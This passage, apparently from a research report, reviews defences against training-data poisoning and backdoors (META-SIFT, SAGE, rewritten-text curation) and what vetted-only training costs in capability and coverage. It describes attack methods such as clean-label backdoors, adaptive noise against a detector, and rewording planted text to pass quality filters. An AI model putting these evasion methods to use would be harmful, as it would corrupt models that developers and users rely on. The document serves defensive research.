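A small separate network learns to assign the weights. The researchers train several pairs of model and weighting network, and give each pair randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images. They then average each image's weights across the pairs and keep the images with the highest averages in each category. On CIFAR-10 this took about 500 seconds on their hardware, while three of the five methods they compared it with took more than 5,000.

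The 1,000 images that META-SIFT selected contained no poison under any of the 12 attacks tested on CIFAR-10, hence the claim of 100% precision. It did equally well on three small subsets of ImageNet. On photographs of traffic signs, I-BAU cut attack success from 97.43% to 10.65% when it used images selected by META-SIFT as its reference set, slightly better than with 1,000 randomly chosen clean images. When the reference images were drawn at random from the poisoned data, attack success was still 96.55%.

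Zeng and colleagues also tested META-SIFT against an attacker who knows how it works. They added faint noise to the poisoned images so that META-SIFT would rate them as clean. The noise raised the images' scores, but no poisoned image reached the top 1,000.

All of these results come from image attacks known by early 2023, and the software's inventors ran the tests. The central assumption would fail against an attack whose examples a clean model predicts easily, and the ordinary-looking answers in *Phantom Transfer* might well be such examples. META-SIFT can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which the researchers say is too little to train a good model on directly.

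Han and colleagues later tried META-SIFT as a filter, discarding the 1,000 images with the lowest scores. It removed at most about 105 of 500 poisoned images. META-SIFT was designed to find some images that are certainly clean, which is easier than finding all the poisoned ones. Still, the result shows that a developer can't get a clean training set just by discarding the images it scores lowest.

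### Verified poison as well as verified clean data

A reviewer who checks examples carefully enough to certify them as clean will sometimes find a poisoned one. Most defences discard these, but SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, uses them. For CIFAR-10 it needs only 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten categories and two poisoned ones.

A set this small cannot train a classifier, so SAGE learns what makes images similar from a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. It then compares every unvetted image with the 22 verified ones and estimates the chance that it is poisoned:

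chance of poison = Σ exp(τ × sⱼ) × gⱼ / Σ exp(τ × sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the image's similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes any image with a score of 0.5 or more. Checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

The researchers tested three clean-label attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image, each with 500 poisoned images at three strengths. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total, or at most 2% of the dataset. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, fell to 5% or less. A rival method called EPIC, which uses no verified examples, also reduced the success rate to 5% in one of these tests, but it discarded 20,174 images, compared with 897 for SAGE.

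The advantage over Deep k-NN, which uses only the images' ordinary labels, was smaller. Deep k-NN removed fewer than 410 images and kept attack success at 20% or below in every CIFAR-10 test. Each test had 20 trials, so the difference between 5% and 20% is three trials. Using verified poison improves on this simple method, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

SAGE did less well on harder problems. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though attack success still fell from 30% to 10%. Clean-label backdoors also proved more stubborn:

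| Backdoor | Attack success without a defence | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

The choice of clean images for experts to verify matters more than the number. When the researchers chose these images at random instead of taking the same number from each category, SAGE wrongly removed roughly ten times as many clean images. If none of a category's images had been verified, SAGE presumably had no similar example to help identify the clean ones. The same problem could affect rare languages or subjects in a text dataset.

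The figure of 22 images also understates the work, because somebody has to find the two poisoned ones. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the images were poisoned. If reviewers recognised 14% of clean-label poison, as in *META-SIFT*, they would have to look at about 1,400 images to flag two poisoned ones, and they would also flag about 130 clean images. Telling the poisoned images from the clean ones would take the kind of forensic examination that Han and colleagues have in mind.

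SAGE is therefore best suited to use after an attack, when an investigation has confirmed a few poisoned examples and the developer wants to find the rest. Even then, it relies on the poisoned examples resembling one another. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make them more varied, but they did not test this, or what happens if one of the 20 "clean" images is poisoned.

### Adding rewritten text

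Another group of researchers protects a model by adding good text to the training data instead of removing bad text. A language model rewrites existing answers, and software chooses which versions to keep. The researchers call this "curation", but it involves no vetting.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, observed that safe answers have unusually low perplexity for models trained to be safe, meaning that these models predict them easily. The team therefore had a language model rewrite ordinary answers in many ways, kept the three lowest-perplexity versions that were still readable and helpful, and repeated this for five rounds.

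The researchers then trained four models, each with 6 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 10,000 questions and answers, 5% of them harmful. With 2,000 examples, adding an equal amount of rewritten text cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 answered from 81.5% to 23.5%. With 10,000 examples, the share across the four models fell from between 74% and 93% to between 14% and 38%. The models had already been pretrained, so this stage, which the paper describes as pretraining, only simulated it.

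The protection was weaker when an attacker fine-tuned the model after the team had trained it on rewritten text. Llama 3 then answered 43.1% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples, compared with 95.2% without the rewritten text. For ChatGLM, the rate fell only from 100% to 83.5%. The defence failed against larger numbers of harmful examples.

Much of the same team took the opposite approach in *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o worked phrases about safety and responsibility into the answers, and the software kept the versions with the highest perplexity, as long as their helpfulness had dropped by no more than 10%. The researchers rewrote 5% of the fine-tuning data, so training took no longer. They used the rewritten text before, during and after the attack, and the paper's 2025 version reports safe answers up to 100% of the time.

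Both methods seem to work, although one lowers perplexity and the other raises it. This suggests perplexity is not the main cause. A simpler explanation is that the rewritten text picks up the rewriting model's careful tone, which counteracts the harmful examples. This fits a result from the first paper, in which Llama 3 answered only 20.9% of harmful requests when real safety examples were added without any rewriting, about the same as with rewritten general text.

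Neither study tested a backdoor. The added text opposes openly harmful answers, so there is little reason to expect it to affect behaviour that appears only with an unknown trigger. A developer who relies on rewritten text also has to trust the model that wrote it, and experiments on hidden traits give some reason to doubt that model.

### When this beats training on vetted data alone

Training on vetted data alone is safer when there is enough of it for the task. If experts can read all the data needed to fine-tune a model for a hospital, adding unvetted data mainly gives attackers a chance to poison the model. The risk is especially high when attackers insert false statements, because software that measures similarity can barely distinguish a correct drug dose from a wrong one.

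A reference set is more useful when the vetted data is far too small to train on, as 22 images or 5% of a dataset would be. It also suits cases where the developer can lose some clean data without much harm. In the CIFAR-10 tests of single-picture attacks, SAGE removed about 0.6% to 1% of the clean images and missed at most 4% of the poisoned ones. If a similar method did as well on a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would leave about ten poisoned documents and discard up to 10 million clean ones. That loss would matter little to developers who already discard 95% of web pages.

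That result is still hypothetical for text. The method would also need examples of the poison, and reviewers reading at random would have to read about 8 million documents to find two. Without them, the developer has to rely on vetted clean data alone, which did little against the subtler attacks in *Insider Training*.

The two approaches suit different stages of training, so a developer can combine them by using only vetted data for fine-tuning and checking pretraining data against a vetted reference set. Even an unreliable check is worth running on pretraining data if it costs little and removes few clean documents.

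## What a smaller training set costs in model capability

A developer who trains only on vetted data gives up most of the text that current models learn from. Researchers can predict much of the resulting loss in capability, because performance depends on the amount of training data in a fairly regular way.

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss on text outside the training set (lower is better). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that when data is the only limit, loss is proportional to 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens. By that formula, cutting the data to a tenth raises the loss by about 24%.

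Later work gave the relationship its usual form, the Chinchilla scaling law, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain term by term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. E is the loss that no model can remove, because language itself is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by a model that is too small, and the term with D is the loss added by too little data. Vetting shrinks D, which makes the data term larger, and a bigger model cannot make up for a large data term.

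Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade model size against data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that, as the budget grows, the two should increase at nearly the same rate. This became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Developers now go far beyond that ratio. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Total token counts are also much larger than they were. DeepSeek (2026) trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 23.8 trillion tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, for a model released in November.

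### How large a model 10 billion vetted tokens could serve

At 20,000 tokens an hour and $50 an hour, experts would take 500,000 hours to read and approve 10 billion tokens, at a cost of $25 million. A large developer could afford this, but the set would be only 0.07% of the size of Beam's unique text.

The best model size for this set depends on how often the developer repeats the text and how much computing power is available. The table gives three estimates. The last two scale up results from much smaller datasets.

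| Basis for the estimate | Passes over the data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 1 | 500 million |
| Chai and Xiong's best predicted run | 5 or 6 | 2 to 3 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues' largest recommended run | 3 | 44 billion |

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the middle estimate, based on many small models trained on limited amounts of web text. With 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that loss is lowest for a model with 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 passes over the data. Within the range they tested, using more computing power than that makes the model worse.

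Lovelace and colleagues found that much larger models can still help when training data is limited. They compared the models that different scaling laws recommended for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget. Under the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, the recommended model had 700 million parameters and was trained for ten passes over the data. Under their own law, it had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three passes, and it reached a perplexity of 17.73 against 20.44 (lower is better). The Chinchilla law's recommended model for half the computing budget had reached 18.95, so doubling the budget under that law made the result worse.

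The gain from the larger model was modest, though. With half the computing budget, the best model size under their law was 700 million parameters, and that model reached a perplexity of 18.48. Tripling the model's size and doubling the computing power therefore lowered perplexity by 4%. A developer with 10 billion vetted tokens would probably get most of the benefit from a model with a few billion parameters. A larger model might use the text slightly better, but it could not learn facts that the text leaves out.

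Some developers have limited training data even without vetting. *Arkios* (2026), which describes an English and Nepali model, reports finding only about 4.18 billion unique tokens of Nepali. It expects that a larger model trained on the same data would improve much more in English than in Nepali.

### Selecting for quality and excluding for security

Developers already discard most web text and get better models as a result, so a smaller training set does not always make a model less capable. Two well-known filtered datasets from 2024 are FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. FineWeb-Edu keeps only those pages from FineWeb, a larger web collection, that software scores at least 3 on a 0-to-5 scale of educational value. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), this removed about 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline is stricter still, keeping 1% to 2% of the text in Common Crawl, or about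 3.8 trillion tokens.

Filtering training data for quality has produced useful but modest gains. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.4% higher with FineWeb-Edu than with unfiltered FineWeb, and 2.0% higher with a DCLM-style filter. For a 7-billion-parameter model of a different design, the gains were 0.5% and 1.5%. The paper also introduces a successor, FineWeb-Mask, which is selected for variety as well as quality and did better than FineWeb-Edu.

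Newer collections try to avoid throwing away good text. Reflection AI sorted web pages into mathematics, code, other science and general text, then built a separate filter for each group. The standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text the company kept, about 1.8 trillion tokens. Other developers reuse public collections that someone else has filtered. For example, about 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) came from a collection by the chip company NVIDIA.

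Developers adopt a quality filter because models trained on the filtered text score better, and they can drop it if scores don't improve. Vetting for security excludes pages because no trusted person has checked them, regardless of the effect on scores, even though a sound unchecked page is as useful for training as a sound checked one. Reviewed sources may be better written than the average web page, which could offset part of the loss. But a developer could get that benefit by selecting for good writing directly, without losing the good pages that no expert had read.

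Even quality filtering may stop helping as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions of the same text. The models trained on filtered text performed better when computing power was limited. But among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered text performed better after enough training. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

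This is unlikely to affect practice soon. The researchers estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their web collection would beat training on text selected by one common filter only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. But the finding suggests that excluding unvetted text will sacrifice more capability as developers get more computing power, because they will be able to train usefully on more of the text they now discard.

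The experiment does not show that models are safe from poisoning. Mohri and colleagues note that false text that looks just like good text could still do harm, and they expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents say it is Copenhagen. When they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. An attacker would try to change that ratio for one chosen topic.

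### Models trained only on openly licensed text

No one has trained a large general model on text that experts reviewed item by item. In the closest large-scale test, researchers trained only on text that was out of copyright or openly licensed. They chose this text for legal and ethical reasons, not to prevent poisoning.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. To compare this with other collections, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each collection and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

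| Training text | Openly licensed or public domain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| KL3M (mostly government documents) | Yes | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | Mostly | 37.6 |
| The Pile | No | 39.6 |
| Common Pile, filtered | Yes | 40.8 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | No | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | No | 43.7 |

Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the gap of 2.9 points between the Common Pile and FineWeb comes from the kind of text rather than the amount. The model trained on the Common Pile matched the FineWeb model on school science questions and scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. It did much worse on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue (39.9 against 48.2). Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking HellaSwag scores to text about hobbies, sports and personal life, and the Common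 Pile has little of this text. Common Corpus is about as large as the unfiltered Common Pile but covers more languages, which probably lowered its score on these English tests.

The team then trained two full-size models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The next table compares them with models of similar size on eleven tests, two of which involve writing code.

| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
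|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 54.3 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Comma is clearly competitive with older models given the same amount of training, but much of its advantage comes from the coding tests. Without them, the first Comma model averages 58.9 and Llama 1 averages 59.9. Most of the older models were also trained on web text filtered less carefully than developers would filter it now, so the smaller experiment with FineWeb is a better measure of how much the restriction reduces capability per token.

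Qwen3, a current model, scored 77.0 on MMLU, compared with 42.4 for the first Comma model and 49.8 for the second. Kandpal and colleagues warn that this comparison is not reliable, because Qwen3 had 18 or 36 times as much training as the Comma models and its developers may have prepared the data differently. But restricting the sources also limits how long training can usefully continue, and the Comma models were already repeating their text. The first made six passes over many sources. The second used the same mixture twice, and the team thinks this much repetition probably held it back.

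A set chosen for security would be even smaller. About 41% of the text in Comma's training mixture came from Stack Exchange, GitHub and ordinary web pages, all of which Alber and colleagues classed as vulnerable. Dropping them would leave around 350 billion unique tokens, nearly half of them patents. Comma's team checked some sources by hand, including the 1,000 largest web domains, but they checked who owned the text, not whether it was true.

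### How far repetition stretches a small set

The simplest way to get more from a vetted set is to train on it several times, although each pass also repeats any poison that reviewers missed. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the standard 2023 result that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as training on new text. Further passes help noticeably until about the sixteenth, and the benefit ends at around 40 passes.

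Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition more directly. If U is the number of unique tokens and D the total including repeats, they define the value of a repeated token as

η = (Uₑ − U) / (D − U)

where Uₑ is the amount of entirely fresh text that would give the same loss. A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as new text, and 0 means that they are worthless. On a second pass, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to one half after four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300. By this measure, five passes over 10 billion vetted tokens would be worth about 30 billion fresh ones (10 + 40 × 0.5).

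The best number of passes over a fixed dataset is lower for larger models. With 1 billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. Showing the model the same batch of text many times in a row did far more damage than returning to it once per pass. Computer code lost its usefulness after fewer repeats than prose.

Specialist text behaves similarly when mixed with web pages. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) drew 80% of the training text from 100 million tokens of either medical papers or court decisions and took the rest from the web. An 80-million-parameter model did best with 16 or more passes over the court decisions, while a 520-million-parameter model did best with 12. For medical papers, the larger model did best with eight. A developer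 who chose the number of passes by testing a small model would therefore repeat the vetted text too often in a large one.

Changes to the training method can help a little. Lovelace and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, cut the damage from repetition by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that hides random parts of the text during training, and estimates that it helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. These gains are useful to a developer who is short of text, but they are far too small to make up for having billions of tokens instead of trillions.

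### Whether rewritten text is still vetted

Having a language model rewrite the vetted documents stretches them further than repeating them does. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a system that keeps adjusting its rewriting model to produce text that the model in training can still learn from. The paper reports that SynPro gave 5.2 times as many effective tokens as simple repetition, where effective tokens are the amount of unique text that would produce an equally good model. If that ratio held for the 10-billion-token set, the equivalent of 30 billion fresh tokens from repetition would become about 156 billion. Even this optimistic extrapolation gives only about 1% of Beam's unique text.

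Developers can also rewrite text on a very large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested different instructions and models for rephrasing web pages, then used the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens. But the web supplies far more variety than a vetted set would.

Rewriting creates a security problem because the experts approved only the original document. Almost any model good enough to do the rewriting will have learned from unvetted web text. It might add a false statement or pass on a hidden trait of the kind that Cloud and colleagues found in lists of numbers. Copyright raises a similar question. The Common Pile leaves out text from models trained on unlicensed data because it was unclear whether such text could carry an open licence.

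There is a reasonable case for being less strict about security. An attacker can easily post a web page, but to corrupt the rewritten text they would have to poison the rewriting model in a way that affects how it rewrites ordinary documents. The developer can also compare each rewritten document with its original and reject any that makes new claims, which is much easier than judging whether a document is true.

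It would not reveal a hidden trait, though, and heavy rewriting can make one more likely. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web documents as encyclopaedia articles, which averaged 708 tokens compared with 1,243 for the source collection, so four rewritten versions of each document would make up about 70% of the combined text. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, the strength of a hidden bias depended on the share of text from the biased model, so using one model for all the rewriting is riskier than using several.

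Rewritten text is therefore best treated as unvetted text from a fairly trustworthy source. A developer who insists on fully vetted data could train the rewriting model on vetted text alone, but a model trained on only 10 billion tokens would not write very well.

### Why small fine-tuning sets do not solve the problem

Fine-tuning needs far less data, and repeating data works much better in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating a small set of worked solutions can teach a model to reason through long problems better than training on a larger set. A good fine-tuning set can therefore be small enough for experts to read in full.

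Small sets work in fine-tuning because the model has already learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason from trillions of tokens of pretraining. The fine-tuning examples mainly teach it which of those abilities to use and how to present an answer. A model trained from scratch has to learn all of that from its training text. A set of 20,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 10 million tokens. By the old rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to pretrain a model with 500,000 parameters, and the Comma models are 14,000 times larger.

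Strict vetting is practical for fine-tuning, but the developer still depends on a pretrained model that learned from unvetted text. If that model was poisoned, fine-tuning it on clean data does not reliably remove the poison.

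## Which languages, people and subjects vetting leaves out

Vetting removes text unevenly, so average test scores don't show all the harm done by a smaller training set. A curator who cannot read everything tends to admit material that resembles what trusted people have already approved, such as encyclopaedia articles and newspapers. Other material is left out until an expert can judge it, and most languages and many trades have few experts a developer could hire.

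Most of the evidence on what vetting leaves out comes from automated filters, which researchers can rerun on millions of pages. Human experts might treat unfamiliar writing more fairly than these filters do. But a developer who admits only Wikipedia, books and established news sites applies much the same preference as the filters, and applies it more strictly.

### Whose writing the older filters kept

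In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter scores a text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers and compared the scores with census data.

Articles from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, the average score was 6.9 percentage points lower in an entirely rural county than in an entirely urban one, and one point higher where local home values were twice as high. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

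The scores also had little to do with accuracy, so a filter like this penalises rural students without keeping out false news. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, while an opinion piece about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food.

Lists of banned words can have larger effects. C4, a widely used collection of web text, excludes every page that contained a word from a list first compiled for search-engine suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recovered the excluded pages and used software to estimate each page's variety of English.

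| Variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Much of the removed text was harmless. When the researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and some of the other groups were about medicine, science and law. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of these, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

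A filter can also favour some occupations. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. A GPT-3-style filter set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors. Set to keep only the top 10%, it kept 37% of those by game developers. Software for detecting English also removed many English pages from Asia, partly because they contained passages in other languages. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe.

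Lucy and colleagues did not find some of the biases they expected. Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, even on the same topic, and a country's scores were not significantly linked to its economic output. The researchers also point out that exclusion is not always a harm, because some writers would rather not have their work used for training.

Filtering can make an existing imbalance worse. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) call this exclusion amplification. They tested a common filter that uses OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well a caption matches its image, keeping the top 30% of 12.8 million captioned images. English captions passed 48% of the time, which would raise their share from 35.5% to about 57%. Among images with one detected face, software labelled 42% more as male than female before filtering, and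 64% more afterwards.

But images the software associated with Black people passed more often than those it associated with white people, and girls' faces passed more often than boys'. The software guessed gender, age and race from the picture, so all these rates are approximate.

### What current filters do

Stricter modern filters seem to keep even less text in minority dialects. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured the share of documents in African American Language in 12 collections of training text. It was 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a more strictly filtered subset of FineWeb. They also tested 16 filters, most of which were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language.

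These counts are uncertain because the dialect software mislabels many documents. Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of documents from C4. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of those the software had labelled as African American Language with at least 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu may therefore come from removing junk. Dodge and colleagues used the same software, so their removal rates are uncertain too.

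*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested rule-based and classifier-based filters meant to reduce harm and found that all of them removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Quality filters appeared to affect men more, but they did not necessarily remove harmful text.

Outside English, the main difficulty is a shortage of approved examples for training a filter. *FineWeb2* adapts its rules to each language, but according to *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) it uses only simple rules, such as dropping very short pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that common pipelines filter out minority dialects and small languages, partly because software often fails to recognise a page's language.

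Researchers can adapt an English quality filter to other languages, and early results are encouraging. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared models trained on text selected by an adapted filter with models trained on text selected by a filter built for many languages. Tests of regional and cultural knowledge showed no bias from the adaptation. However, the comparison was designed to exclude any bias the English filter already had, so it does not show whether the original filter is biased.

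Strict filtering can also benefit a language with less text than English. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained several times on a small, high-quality selection did better than models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. The advantage lasted through seven passes. However, German is still one of the languages with the most text on the web, and the study did not test other languages.

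Better scores can also hide a loss of coverage. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which keeping only English captions improved results on tests centred on Western culture but weakened the model's understanding of other cultures and its performance for poorer groups. A developer who relies on standard tests could therefore see the higher scores and miss these losses.

### Subjects that reviewed sources cover badly

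The best-documented gap is in practical and informal knowledge. The Common Pile, for example, has little text about hobbies, sports and personal life. Lucy and colleagues found that filters gave low scores to pages about fashion, furniture and shopping. Many of these pages probably relied on pictures and contained mostly product names.

Programming is harder for a security-minded curator to cover, because programmers publish working code and explain how to fix common errors on GitHub and Stack Exchange, two of the sources that Alber and colleagues classed as vulnerable. Textbooks and official manuals are safer but cover fewer of the problems that arise from combining several pieces of software.

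Vetted datasets cover recent events poorly because review takes time. Even 1,000 full-time experts would need more than three months to read 10 billion tokens. By the time they finished, the dataset could be out of date on some subjects, even if every document was current when they started.

Vetting could plausibly exclude material on rare diseases, though this effect has not been measured. Medical journals publish reports on many of these diseases, so a curator who accepted all of PubMed would keep much of the existing knowledge. A curator who required experts to review each item might find only a handful of doctors able to do it. Either way, patients' accounts of living with a disease would probably be lost, because they mostly appear on forums.

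### What happens when a developer removes a subject on purpose

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro because anyone can download the model. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

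Removing security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. One reason is that the removal covered only part of the training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security data from midtraining and reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks, which probably taught many of the same skills.

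If vetting excludes a practical subject, a model may still learn much of the skill from related material. It is less likely to learn isolated facts this way. General medical text can teach a model how doctors reason about doses, but not the correct dose of a rarely used drug.

### Whether some bad text makes a model easier to correct

Vetting also removes offensive and low-quality text that a model might learn from. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to correct later. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4 and varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

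Their hypothesis concerns how a model represents concepts internally. A model often stores a concept as a direction in a space of many dimensions. When it has more concepts than dimensions, some of them have to share. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 1 means that two concepts lie along the same line, so changing one also changes the other. In a very small model, the researchers found that a concept with little training data was more entangled than the rest, and that adding data reduced this.

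The researchers used steering to correct the full-size models. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction for toxicity as it generates text. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts and the loss on ordinary text, all of which are better when lower.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
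| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Training on toxic text made the model more toxic without steering but less toxic with it, though the size of this benefit depends on the comparison. In the last two rows, where steering did similar damage to general ability, the model trained on toxic text was much less toxic on one set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the other. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, also worked better on models trained on toxic text. The benefit from steering began to shrink beyond about 10% toxic text.

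This is evidence against removing all unpleasant text, but it does not justify leaving poisoned text in. The researchers knew what they wanted to correct and had thousands of labelled examples of it, while a developer with an undiscovered backdoor would have neither that knowledge nor the examples. The models were also small, and the toxic text was easy to recognise.

### When thin coverage helps an attacker

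Narrow coverage could itself be a security weakness, because a few planted documents can dominate a subject on which the training set has little else. Vetting removes honest documents as well as planted ones, so its effect depends on which it removes faster:

planted documents per honest one, after vetting = the same ratio before vetting × (share of planted documents that pass / share of honest documents that pass)

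Suppose there are 1,000 honest pages about a small region and ten planted ones. A filter passes only 5% of the honest pages because local people write in an unfamiliar style. It passes half of the planted ones because the attacker imitates Wikipedia. That leaves 50 honest pages and five planted ones, so the planted share rises from 1% to 9%. If experts who knew the region passed 90% of the honest pages and 10% of the planted ones, the planted share would instead fall to about 0.1%.

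These pass rates are invented, but an attacker can exploit a filter that favours certain writing styles. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its "educational" score enough to pass the filter. Unlike an honest writer in a minority dialect, an attacker has a reason to reword text this way.

Other evidence supports parts of the argument that vetting would make a trained model easier to mislead on obscure subjects, but the conclusion is still an inference. Most of the smaller Wikipedia editions that Carlini's team studied seemed easier to poison than the English one. Obscure subjects are also unlikely to have the large majority of correct pages that Mohri and colleagues found for exam questions.

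The argument applies mainly to false statements and biases, because honest text does little to dilute a backdoor. And if a curator excludes a subject completely, an attacker cannot poison the training data on it, but users will still ask about it. A model that searches the web for answers may then find planted text, as chatbots apparently did with bixonimania.

### Depending on a few curators

Many training sets already depend on a few sources and tools. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. Three large image collections, LAION-400M, LAION-5B and DataComp-1B, were all filtered with CLIP, a model whose training data OpenAI never released. An undetected flaw in CLIP could have affected all three.

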